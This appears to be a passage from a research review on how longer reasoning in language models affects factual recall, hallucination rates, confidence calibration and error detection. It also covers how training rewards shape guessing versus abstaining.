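The other question described a girl whose kidneys had fused at their lower ends and asked which structure stops such kidneys from rising to their normal position. A model correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery. When the researchers made it think again, it produced false information about the anatomy and changed to a wrong answer. Because the model had first answered correctly, missing knowledge isn't the only reason longer reasoning can fail.

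A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8% accuracy when trained on 1,000 examples and 60.3% when trained on 23,000, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples averaged 68.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute this improvement largely to greater knowledge, but larger models also tend to reason better. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) proposes separating the two by checking each reasoning step for factual accuracy and measuring how far it narrows down the answer.

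Accuracy also stays flat in newer medical tests, but missing facts may not be the reason. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 audited 148 patient records. It scored 71.6% at low effort and 72.3% at both medium and high effort, a difference of one case, while its output grew by 72%. The model could consult the records, so it may have struggled to find the relevant entries or choose between similar labels. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy was 25% at low effort and 26% at high effort, where it took over six times as long to respond. Those cases required reading medical images, which more reasoning may not improve.

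### An information limit on recall

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why more reasoning can't supply a missing fact. They call a fact arbitrary if, given only the question, each of m candidate answers is equally likely to be correct, and facts about other questions don't help predict the answer. A stranger's birthday is nearly arbitrary in this sense, because someone who hasn't seen it recorded can only guess among 365 or 366 dates.

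Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T all the text it generates and R its final response. The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, so I(A; M) measures how much knowing the model's weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates.

The correct answer can affect the response only by way of the training data, which shaped the model, which then generates the text. The data-processing inequality states that no step in such a chain can add information about where it started:

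I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

The response can't contain more information about the correct answer than the reasoning text does, and the reasoning text can't contain more than the model does. This limit applies however long the model reasons. It also applies to sampling many answers and taking a vote, and to comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate. It doesn't apply to searching the web, which brings in information from outside the model.

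To turn this into a limit on accuracy, Zhao and colleagues use Fano's inequality. Let e be the chance that the response is not correct, counting abstentions as errors. Before anyone sees the response, there are log m bits of uncertainty about the answer. Afterwards, at most log 2 is left about whether the response is correct. If it is wrong, there may be up to log m left about which candidate is right, which contributes e log m on average. The remaining uncertainty is also log m − I(A; R), so

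log m − I(A; R) ≤ log 2 + e log m.

Since I(A; R) can't exceed I(A; M), rearranging gives

e ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m,

where I stands for I(A; M). With logarithms to base 2, log 2 is one bit. For 1,024 possible answers, log m is 10 bits, and the minimum error is 1 − (I + 1)/10.

The table compares this minimum with the error of an ideal guesser in two hypothetical cases. In the partial-clue case, the model has the same amount of information about every answer, enough to rule out some candidates. In the all-or-nothing case, it has stored some answers completely and has no information about the rest.

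| Average stored information | Minimum error from the bound | Error with partial clues | Error with all-or-nothing storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 bit | 80% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 5 bits | 40% | 97% | 50% |
| 10 bits | No constraint | 0% | 0% |

If a model stores five bits about every answer, it can narrow 1,024 candidates to 32, which leaves a 3% chance of guessing correctly. But it could also average five bits per answer by storing half the answers fully and nothing about the rest, and then it can get about 50% right. The bound permits up to 60% in both cases, so it is a loose limit, and the amount of stored information alone doesn't determine how reliable a model can be.

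### What the limit explains

Under the bound, a model could reach its maximum accuracy after a few sentences and stay there however long it kept reasoning. The data-processing inequality also allows information to be lost along the way, so longer reasoning can lead a model to abandon a right answer, but the inequality doesn't imply that it will.

The limit is also the same for a direct answer as for one that follows 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so it can't by itself explain why accuracy rises with a little reasoning and then levels off. That also requires assuming that a short trace usually recovers most of what the model has stored. Zhao and colleagues suggest this explanation, and their results fit it, but it is a finding about current models and doesn't follow from the theorem.

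The bound is of little use when a model has encoded the fact. The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, and the remaining difficulty was recalling them. Facts in SimpleQA are often more obscure, but nobody has measured how many bits a given model holds about them. Without that measurement, researchers risk circular reasoning if they conclude that information is missing because more computation didn't help. A better test would first sort questions by whether the model has encoded the answer, as Calderon and colleagues did, and then increase the reasoning budget for each group.

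Real facts are also seldom arbitrary. A person's name offers clues to their nationality, and the year of an award must fall within the recipient's career. Zhao and colleagues cover this by replacing the equal chances with the actual uncertainty about the answer given the question, written H:

e ≥ (H − I − log 2)/log m.

If one candidate is very likely initially, H is small and the bound allows high accuracy even with no stored information. A model that reaches a likely candidate by reasoning may therefore often be right without recalling anything. The bound also does not constrain accuracy on a yes-or-no question, because log m is only one bit.

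In the formula, H is zero for a mathematics question such as "What is 17 × 24?" because the question fully determines its answer. The model still has to know how to multiply, but it doesn't need to have stored 408. Many questions require both recall and reasoning, such as a science problem in which the model must recall a principle and then apply it. More reasoning can help the model apply the principle even if it can't help the model recall it.

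### Why more answers can mean more errors

The bound limits correct answers, but a model can avoid wrong ones by abstaining. Zhao and colleagues therefore split the hallucination ratio into two factors:

share of questions answered wrongly = answer rate × error rate among answers.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions and gets half of those wrong, so its hallucination ratio is 30%. If longer reasoning raises its answer rate to 80%, the error rate among its answers must fall to 37.5% to keep the ratio at 30%. The model would then have to answer 50% of all questions correctly, up from 30%, which may be impossible if it hasn't stored enough facts.

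Under the information limit, accuracy can't exceed 30% when there are 1,024 possible answers and the model has two bits of stored information. A model that answers half the questions must then get at least 20% of all questions wrong, and one that answers 80% must get at least 50% wrong. This explains well how errors could rise while accuracy stayed flat, as happened with several of the 14 models. It doesn't explain why longer reasoning makes some models answer more often and others less.

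### The same model with and without search

Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the model has too little information about the answer, and compute-limited if it has enough but hasn't yet made full use of it. More reasoning should help only with compute-limited questions. To test this, they gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that are hard to answer even with a search tool. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film discussed in a 2023 article, and the main clue is that the article's author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

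The table shows GPT-5 mini's results when it could search. The last two rows follow from the first two.

| With search | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.2% | 53.0% |
| Hallucination ratio | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| Answer rate | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Error rate among answers | 28.7% | 13.1% |

With search, the model answered slightly more questions and made half as many errors, so its answers became much more reliable. Without search, its accuracy stayed the same even when it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and its hallucination ratio rose by over 10 points. Since accuracy didn't change, the additional errors must have come from the model answering more questions.

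A model that works for longer with a search tool can run more searches and read more documents, so some of the gain may come from new information rather than from thinking harder about what it had already found. The test also covers only one model and one type of question.

Putting all the information in the prompt from the start avoids this problem. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models had to find a particular sequence in a long text. GPT 5.4's accuracy rose clearly with a larger reasoning budget, and all the models did much worse with little or no reasoning. This is firmer evidence that extra computation can help a model use information it already has. It doesn't show that recall from a model's weights works the same way, because a model can return to any part of a prompt but can't read through everything it learned in training.

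### When reasoning goes past the right answer

More reasoning can hurt even on questions whose answers can be worked out, so missing information is not the only problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows this with tasks built for the purpose. The simplest task states that the reader has two things, such as an apple and an orange, then adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code. It ends by asking how many fruits there are, and the answer is always two.

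The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model to use a larger or smaller reasoning budget. In the natural version, they set no budget, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. When the prompt contained irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned longer. In the natural version with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable, and it improved with a larger budget when the prompt contained irrelevant code.

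In many wrong answers, a model considered the simple solution and then returned to the distracting details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. When models predicted grades without examples, longer reasoning also led some of them to abandon sensible assumptions and rely on misleading information. Giving them a few examples largely fixed this.

The controlled results are better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, since in the natural version a model might reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. On logic puzzles, at least seven of the nine models did worse in their longer natural responses, yet several, including Claude Opus 4, did better when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Gema and colleagues also found no decline on standard arithmetic tests. They show that longer reasoning can do harm, but they were looking for such cases and don't estimate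 how common they are.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) examined how models lose right answers in competition mathematics. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, they forced two 32-billion-parameter models to reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. That drop equals about half a problem, so accuracy essentially levelled off.

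Zhou and colleagues report that, from about 7,000 tokens onwards, answers change from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This threshold is unreliable because their counts don't fit their accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they list 61 harmful changes and 43 helpful ones. With 60 problems, a net loss of 18 right answers would lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, but the reported accuracy rises by about one.

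They read 80 cases in which the DeepSeek model had abandoned a right answer. In 54, it had explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, the model correctly reached 220 within 4,000 tokens, but with a budget of 8,000 it decided that it might have counted some possibilities twice and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 of the 80 cases, it tried a different method and made a mistake.

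Caldarella and colleagues estimated how much accuracy models lose in this way. They cut each reasoning trace at every line break and made the model answer from the text up to that point. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 scored 58.3% after its full reasoning. It would have scored 91.7% if it had always stopped at the first cut where it answered correctly.

No real system could reach that score this way, because choosing the stopping point requires knowing the answer. Qwen3's full traces also averaged more than 370 steps, which gave it many chances to be right. A model wavering between several answers would probably give the right one at some point without having solved the problem. The 33-point gap therefore overstates how often Qwen3 solved a problem and then abandoned the solution.

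Shortening the reasoning didn't solve the problem either. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues stopped models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the length of the reasoning by about half, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the models more often reached a right answer and then ended on a wrong one. The researchers classified the errors that replaced right answers and found mostly faulty logic and misread images. Arithmetic mistakes were not the most common type for any model on any test.

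Newer models also fail some tasks at higher effort that they solve at lower effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 multi-step computer tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up. At that level, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But totals can mislead, because the score fell by only three while the outcomes of 13 tasks changed.

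### How these errors differ from failed recall

Everything needed to check an answer to an AIME problem is either in the problem or in mathematics the model has already learned. The model that changed 220 to 198 could have recounted the cases or written a program to list them. When gpt-oss-20b settled on 2005 as the year of Mylopoulos's award, it could check the year only against its uncertain memory.

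The two kinds of task also differ in what the new errors replace. In the counting and AIME tests, they usually replace correct answers. In closed-book tests that allow abstention, most of gpt-oss-20b's new errors replaced "I don't know". Stopping at the right moment could preserve a correct answer to a mathematics problem, but a model that never stored the award year has no correct answer to preserve and can avoid the error only by declining to answer.

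Voting across several attempts shows the same difference. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that repeated "Wait" prompts first raised accuracy and then lowered it, while using the same budget for separate attempts and taking a majority vote consistently raised accuracy. On closed-book questions, voting barely raised accuracy for most of the models Zhao and colleagues tested, and it reduced errors mainly by making the models abstain more often.

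The distinction is less clear when a model has stored a fact but recalls it unreliably. The medical model first named the right artery and then changed its answer, much like the model that changed its correct answer of 220 to 198. But the medical model's mistake would have been harder for it to catch, because it could check the new answer only against what else it recalled about anatomy, some of which was wrong.

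## How reasoning changes a model's confidence

Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more trustworthy. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than ordinary models in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its reasoning budget grew. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies made different comparisons and asked the models to rate different things.

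### Reasoning models against ordinary models

Yoon and colleagues paired six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same 32-billion-parameter bases and gave them six sets of 1,000 questions. TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of search queries with one clear answer, mainly tested recall. The other four sets came from multiple-choice exams.

Every model received the same instructions to reason its way to an answer, assess its confidence, and then pick one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Some reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence to start that step. The ordinary models also reasoned step by step, so this experiment mostly compares two kinds of reasoning rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

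The table shows four of the pairs on TriviaQA, with the ordinary model or mode first.

| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 71.1% → 76.8% | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 |

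Accuracy changed little in most pairs, so better recall can't explain most of the improvement in calibration. The main change was that the reasoning models had lower confidence. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was slightly less accurate than Qwen2.5 (49% vs. 52%), but its calibration error was lower (0.195 vs. 0.297). If nearly all of the error in both models was overconfidence, average confidence was about 69% for R1-Distill-Qwen and 81% for Qwen2.5.

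The evidence that reasoning models are better at ranking right answers above wrong ones is less consistent. R1-Distill-Qwen gains 0.013 in AUROC, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.02 the researchers found when they resampled the questions. The gains for GLM-Z1 and Qwen3 are much larger.

The Qwen3 result is the most relevant because both modes use the same weights, but its size is doubtful. Qwen3 with thinking on has the same figures as another model, QwQ, on all six question sets, which looks like a copying error. Separate runs with different confidence scales support the direction of the result. When Qwen3 chose among the verbal labels without seeing the percentages, thinking lowered its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079. When it had to give an exact probability, thinking lowered the error from 0.238 to 0.169 on TriviaQA but didn't lower it on NonambigQA.

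The count of 33 is also slightly too high. A comparison counts only if the reasoning model does better on all three measures: calibration error, Brier score and AUROC. The paper reports three exceptions, in which the ordinary model had the higher AUROC, but the full results contain a fourth, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher calibration error than Qwen2.5 on one set of mathematics questions. All four exceptions are on multiple-choice questions, where ordinary models tended to give 95% confidence if their answer was among the options and 85% if they had to choose the closest one. Models don't get this clue on closed-book questions.

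### Why considering alternatives helps

One TriviaQA question asks which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen would have correctly answered Cleisthenes at every point in its reasoning, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether such adjustments make confidence more accurate by cutting each trace at every tenth of its length and having the model give an answer and a confidence level at each cut. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the trace went on, though Qwen3's calibration error showed no clear trend. Ordinary models showed no steady improvement, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before they had done any reasoning.

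The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had it answer again. They used GPT-4.1 for the two more delicate edits. One removed expressions of uncertainty, and the other removed everything that didn't directly support the final answer. In one example, the edit removed the possibility that the Order of the Elephant was Swedish or Norwegian and left only the statement that it was Danish. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

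| | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Also no phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Also no alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The two edits in the middle were made separately, each to traces that already lacked the assessment of confidence. Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most, leaving the model about as badly calibrated as when it didn't reason. Accuracy stayed at 72–73% in every version with reasoning.

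This is good evidence that the model uses the alternatives it has written when it estimates its confidence, but weaker evidence that considering more alternatives would help. That is because the edit left only sentences supporting one answer, and reading such a one-sided case would probably make anyone surer of that answer.

Without the hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident but better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and most of the answers at 95% were right. Hedges in a trace may therefore be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) supports this. It compared answers to the same question and found that, in thinking models, traces that acknowledged uncertainty were about as likely to lead to a right answer as those that didn't.

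Non-reasoning models can learn from examples to consider alternatives. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 after Yoon and colleagues showed it three traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen did so. This was as low as the error of the reasoning model built on the same base. But when they appended "Wait" to make reasoning models think for longer, calibration didn't clearly improve. The study therefore suggests that considering alternatives improves calibration, but gives little evidence that reasoning for longer does.

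### Guessing how sure experts are

Lacombe and colleagues did vary the budget, but they asked models to judge climate experts' confidence, not how likely the models' own answers were to be right. In its reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) marks many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid these labels on 300 statements and asked models to guess them.

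The labels ran from 0 for low to 3 for very high, and a model counted as overconfident if its average guess was above the experts' average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses were 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, judging how strongly a cancer agency believed that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

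A model that labels a finding "very high" is estimating how confident the IPCC was in that finding. The model might be quite unsure of its estimate, but the experiment didn't measure that. A model could also guess every label correctly and still be badly calibrated about its own answers. The result shows that reasoning made this model overestimate scientific certainty, which matters to someone asking about climate research, but it isn't evidence about calibration in the usual sense.

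The effect of the budget on accuracy was also irregular. Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with 64–192 tokens, and fell to 35.7% at 768. With the maximum budget of 24,576 tokens, it was back at 41.7%. At its peak, the model got only ten more statements right than it did without reasoning, so the gain could be chance. Zhao and colleagues saw that small budgets can cut off Gemini's reasoning midway, which may have contributed to the dip.

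With web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. That may be true, but the IPCC publishes the labels next to the statements, so the model may have looked up the answers.

### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, come closer to measuring how a larger reasoning budget affects a model's confidence in its answers. They asked models for an answer and a confidence level from 0 to 100. Two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, answered five sets of questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

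On average, more reasoning made the models both more accurate and better calibrated. On the science questions in GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5 points compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, however, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by much more.

The models may have behaved similarly in both cases, even though the results look opposed. On GPQA, calibration error fell by only 5.5 points while accuracy rose by 10.8. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, average confidence rose by about 5 points. More reasoning seems to raise these models' confidence whatever the subject. Calibration improves where accuracy rises faster than confidence, as it can on science problems. On closed-book questions, accuracy usually levels off early, so the same rise in confidence makes calibration worse.

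Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that some amounts of reasoning improve calibration and others make it worse. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 puzzles with tempting wrong answers, using four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. The average confidence in the table is their reported accuracy plus their reported overconfidence.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Reported calibration error |
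|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46% | 95% | 49 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 98% | 25 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 99% | 34 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 74% | 98% | 25 | 0.015 |

The paper's argument rests on the expected calibration errors in the last column, which can't be right as defined. Expected calibration error ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. With 46% accuracy and 95% confidence, it must be at least 0.49. If the other columns are correct, heavy reasoning halved this model's overconfidence, because accuracy rose sharply while confidence was already near its maximum.

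Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge other limits. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence level, and a model may be more likely to leave out the confidence level when it is unsure. They don't claim statistical significance, they tested a larger Llama model only without reasoning, and they present the results as preliminary. Puzzles of this kind would in any case reveal little about recall.

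Their explanation for overconfidence is still plausible for some traces. They suppose that a model settles on an answer early and that later text mostly supports it, which raises the model's confidence but not its accuracy. In its strict form, the theory implies that the model never changes its answer, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in accuracy from 46% to 74%.

Longer reasoning can also lower confidence. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every valid course timetable under a set of constraints, or every group of numbers with a given sum. They compared each model's stated confidence with the share of all solutions it had found. Models that reasoned briefly found few solutions but were nearly certain of their lists, with calibration errors above 78 points. Models that reasoned at length had errors at least 18 points lower.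 Confidence tended to be lower when reasoning traces were longer. When the researchers stopped models at successive points in their reasoning, later lists were more complete and the models were less confident in them.

Most of these pairs are different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen3-8B appears in both modes. The improvement makes sense because every new solution a model finds proves that its previous list was incomplete, while a model recalling the year of an award gets no similar proof that its earlier answer was wrong.

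### Questions that stay wrong

Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions that a model answered wrongly at all three levels of effort. From low to high effort, the calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They don't attribute these questions to a single question set, so the result can't be read as a finding about SimpleQA. They suggest that longer reasoning reinforces mistaken thinking, and compare this to an earlier finding that people given more time become more confident in answers they don't change.

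Because this group includes only wrong answers, its accuracy is zero. Calibration error therefore equals average confidence, and any rise in confidence counts as harm. On questions that a model got right every time, the same rise would count as an improvement. The group also leaves out every question that more reasoning helped the model answer correctly.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and that more reasoning changes its confidence but none of its answers.

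| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 50 at 80% confidence | 50 at 80% confidence |
| More reasoning | 45 at 100%, 5 at 80% | 10 at 100%, 40 at 80% |

With more reasoning, the model's average confidence rises from 80% to 91%, so it becomes more overconfident. Its confidence in wrong answers also rises, from 80% to 84%. But its confidence becomes much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 0.85. With more reasoning, 82% of the answers it gives with 100% confidence are correct.

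If a model's confidence in its wrong answers rises by 7 points, its confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones better or worse than before, depending on how its confidence in the right answers changed. Either way, a user who reads "95%" literally would trust the wrong answers more.

How a model uses extra reasoning may matter more than the amount. In another experiment, Mei and colleagues gave each trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Asking it to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, while a neutral request to assess the trace could make overconfidence worse. On one chemistry question, o3-mini was 95% sure of a wrong answer. Its confidence stayed at 95% after the neutral request but dropped to 75% when it was asked to find flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got the question wrong, and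 its confidence rose from 90% to 95% under every version of the request. Its calibration also got worse overall.

Newer vision-language models also differ in whether reasoning helps them recognise questions they can't answer. On the unanswerable video questions in *TRAPSBench* (2026), reasoning made one model 4 to 13 points better at declining to answer but made another worse. The paper attributes the difference to how developers trained each model to reason. These questions don't test recall, but the result suggests that findings about confidence in one model family may not apply to others.

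### Low calibration error without useful confidence

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) give a real example of confidence that is accurate on average but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model in several ways on mathematics problems. One version had a calibration error of only 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance. It had apparently learned to give almost every answer a confidence close to its average accuracy of 83%. Another had almost the same calibration error, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797.

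The better version came from the researchers' own method, in which the model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates how often it would get the question right, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and training compares this estimate with whether the answer was right.

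The difference between the two estimates measures how much reasoning changed the model's confidence that its answer was right. On three sets of questions unlike those in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Reasoning therefore provided a little information about whether the answer was right. These models were trained specifically to judge their confidence, so other models may gain less information from their own reasoning.

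The comparison also shows how much training affects confidence. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check, normally regardless of the model's confidence. The table shows how the mathematics training changed the larger model's confidence on factual questions.

| | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC |
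|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.298 | 0.597 | 0.887 | 0.583 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.418 | 0.509 | 0.942 | 0.506 |
| Reward for accurate confidence too | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

When trained with a reward for correct answers only, the model got 5% of SimpleQA questions right with an average confidence of about 99%. Its confidence was useless both for estimating the chance that an answer was right and for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a reward for accurate confidence helped greatly, even though the training used only mathematics, and it lowered accuracy by less than one point on either set. The model was still very overconfident on SimpleQA, and the AUROC figures there are less certain because it got so few answers right.

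All three versions reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee useful confidence. Yoon and colleagues may have found better results partly because of how their chosen models were trained.

### Detecting errors without asking the model

Besides what a model states, users and developers can look for other signs of error, such as a low probability for the words in the answer or disagreement between repeated answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning makes these signs less informative. They applied eight detection methods to four open-weight models, most of them small, and compared direct answers with answers after three kinds of step-by-step prompt.

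A first test with multiple-choice questions measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen option. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MMLU, reasoning raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4%, but the AUROC of this probability fell from 0.72 to 0.64. After reasoning, the model assigned probabilities close to 1 to its choices, including the wrong ones.

This needn't conflict with the better calibration of reasoning models, because the probability of a word and a stated confidence level measure different things. By the end of its trace, gpt-oss-20b had written that Mylopoulos's award came in 2005. The probability that it would then answer "2005" must have been very high, but mainly because the answer followed from the text, so it is weak evidence that the text was true. Asking the model how confident it is at least gives it a chance to take into account the other years it considered.

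In the main experiment, detection got worse with reasoning in 440 of 768 combinations of model, prompt, method and test. That is 57%, not far above the 50% expected if reasoning made no difference, so the average effect is small. The effect varied by method. A method that prompts a model to check an answer against other samples got worse in 68 of 96 cases, while EigenScore, which measures how much the samples differ from one another, got worse in 48 of 96.

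Cheng and colleagues list stated confidence among the signals that worsened most. One model gave a wrong answer to a question about Walter Matthau's first film. After a step-by-step prompt, it cited IMDb and Wikipedia as reliable sources, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But the paper's counts don't suggest that this was typical. The other seven methods account for 398 of the 440 declines, which leaves 42 for stated confidence, fewer than half of its 96 cases.

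Some of the decline may come from a change in which errors remain. If reasoning corrects the errors a model was unsure about, the ones left are those it was confident in all along. A detector will then do worse on the remaining errors even if its score for each answer hasn't changed. Comparing scores for questions the model got wrong both with and without reasoning would help show whether individual errors also became harder to detect.

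*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) summarises another explanation from the same research, that longer responses dilute the information detectors rely on. One way to address this is to monitor the reasoning as it develops. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this using the model's internal activations, but people who can use a model only through its developer's interface can't access them.

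Sampling several answers requires no such access. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the question about Matthau, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 answers in one set and 1 of 20 in another. It appeared too rarely to win a vote, but the disagreement among the answers was a reason to doubt an answer that the model had called certain.

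## How reasoning training changes guessing and recall

When Finlay and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and rewarded only correct answers, it became even more overconfident about facts. Both the original and the trained model reasoned before answering, so the training itself must have caused the change. Most comparisons can't isolate the effect of training, because the trained model usually also writes more before it answers. The most useful experiments start several training runs from the same model, or test a model before and after training while preventing it from reasoning.

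### Why a reward for right answers favours guessing

RLVR usually gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". Suppose a model has a candidate for the year of an award. The table shows how many points it would earn on average by naming that year, compared with zero for abstaining.

| Chance the year is right | No penalty for a wrong answer | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
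|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −8.50 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language model tests grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty to match, so a 90% threshold would carry a penalty of 9 points. Because the threshold is part of the question, a model could learn to adjust its caution to it instead of always being equally cautious.

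In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose eight attempts produce one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. If only right answers earn a point, the average is 1/8, and wrong answers and abstentions are equally far below it, so training discourages both equally. If none of the eight is right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

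If a wrong answer loses a point, the average in the first example is −3/8, so the abstentions score above average and training makes them more likely. This happens whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% confidence threshold for a penalty of 1.

### Changing only the reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training copies of the same models on the same factual questions with different rewards. One reward treated abstentions like wrong answers, and the other gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries not used for training, when the models had no documents to consult. The abstention figures are the share left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

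| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 43.9% | 49.2% | 6.9% |
| Abstentions treated as wrong | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Abstentions score above wrong answers | 43.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 27.7% | 60.1% | 12.2% |
| Abstentions treated as wrong | 31.9% | 67.8% | 0.3% |
| Abstentions score above wrong answers | 23.5% | 25.0% | 51.5% |

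Under the first reward, both models almost stopped abstaining. They got about four more questions right per hundred, but this needn't mean they recalled more, since they also attempted questions they had previously declined. Under the second reward, Llama was as accurate as before training and gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred. Qwen gave 35 fewer wrong answers but also four fewer right ones. Only the reward differed between the two training runs, so this is strong evidence that the reward affects how readily a model guesses.

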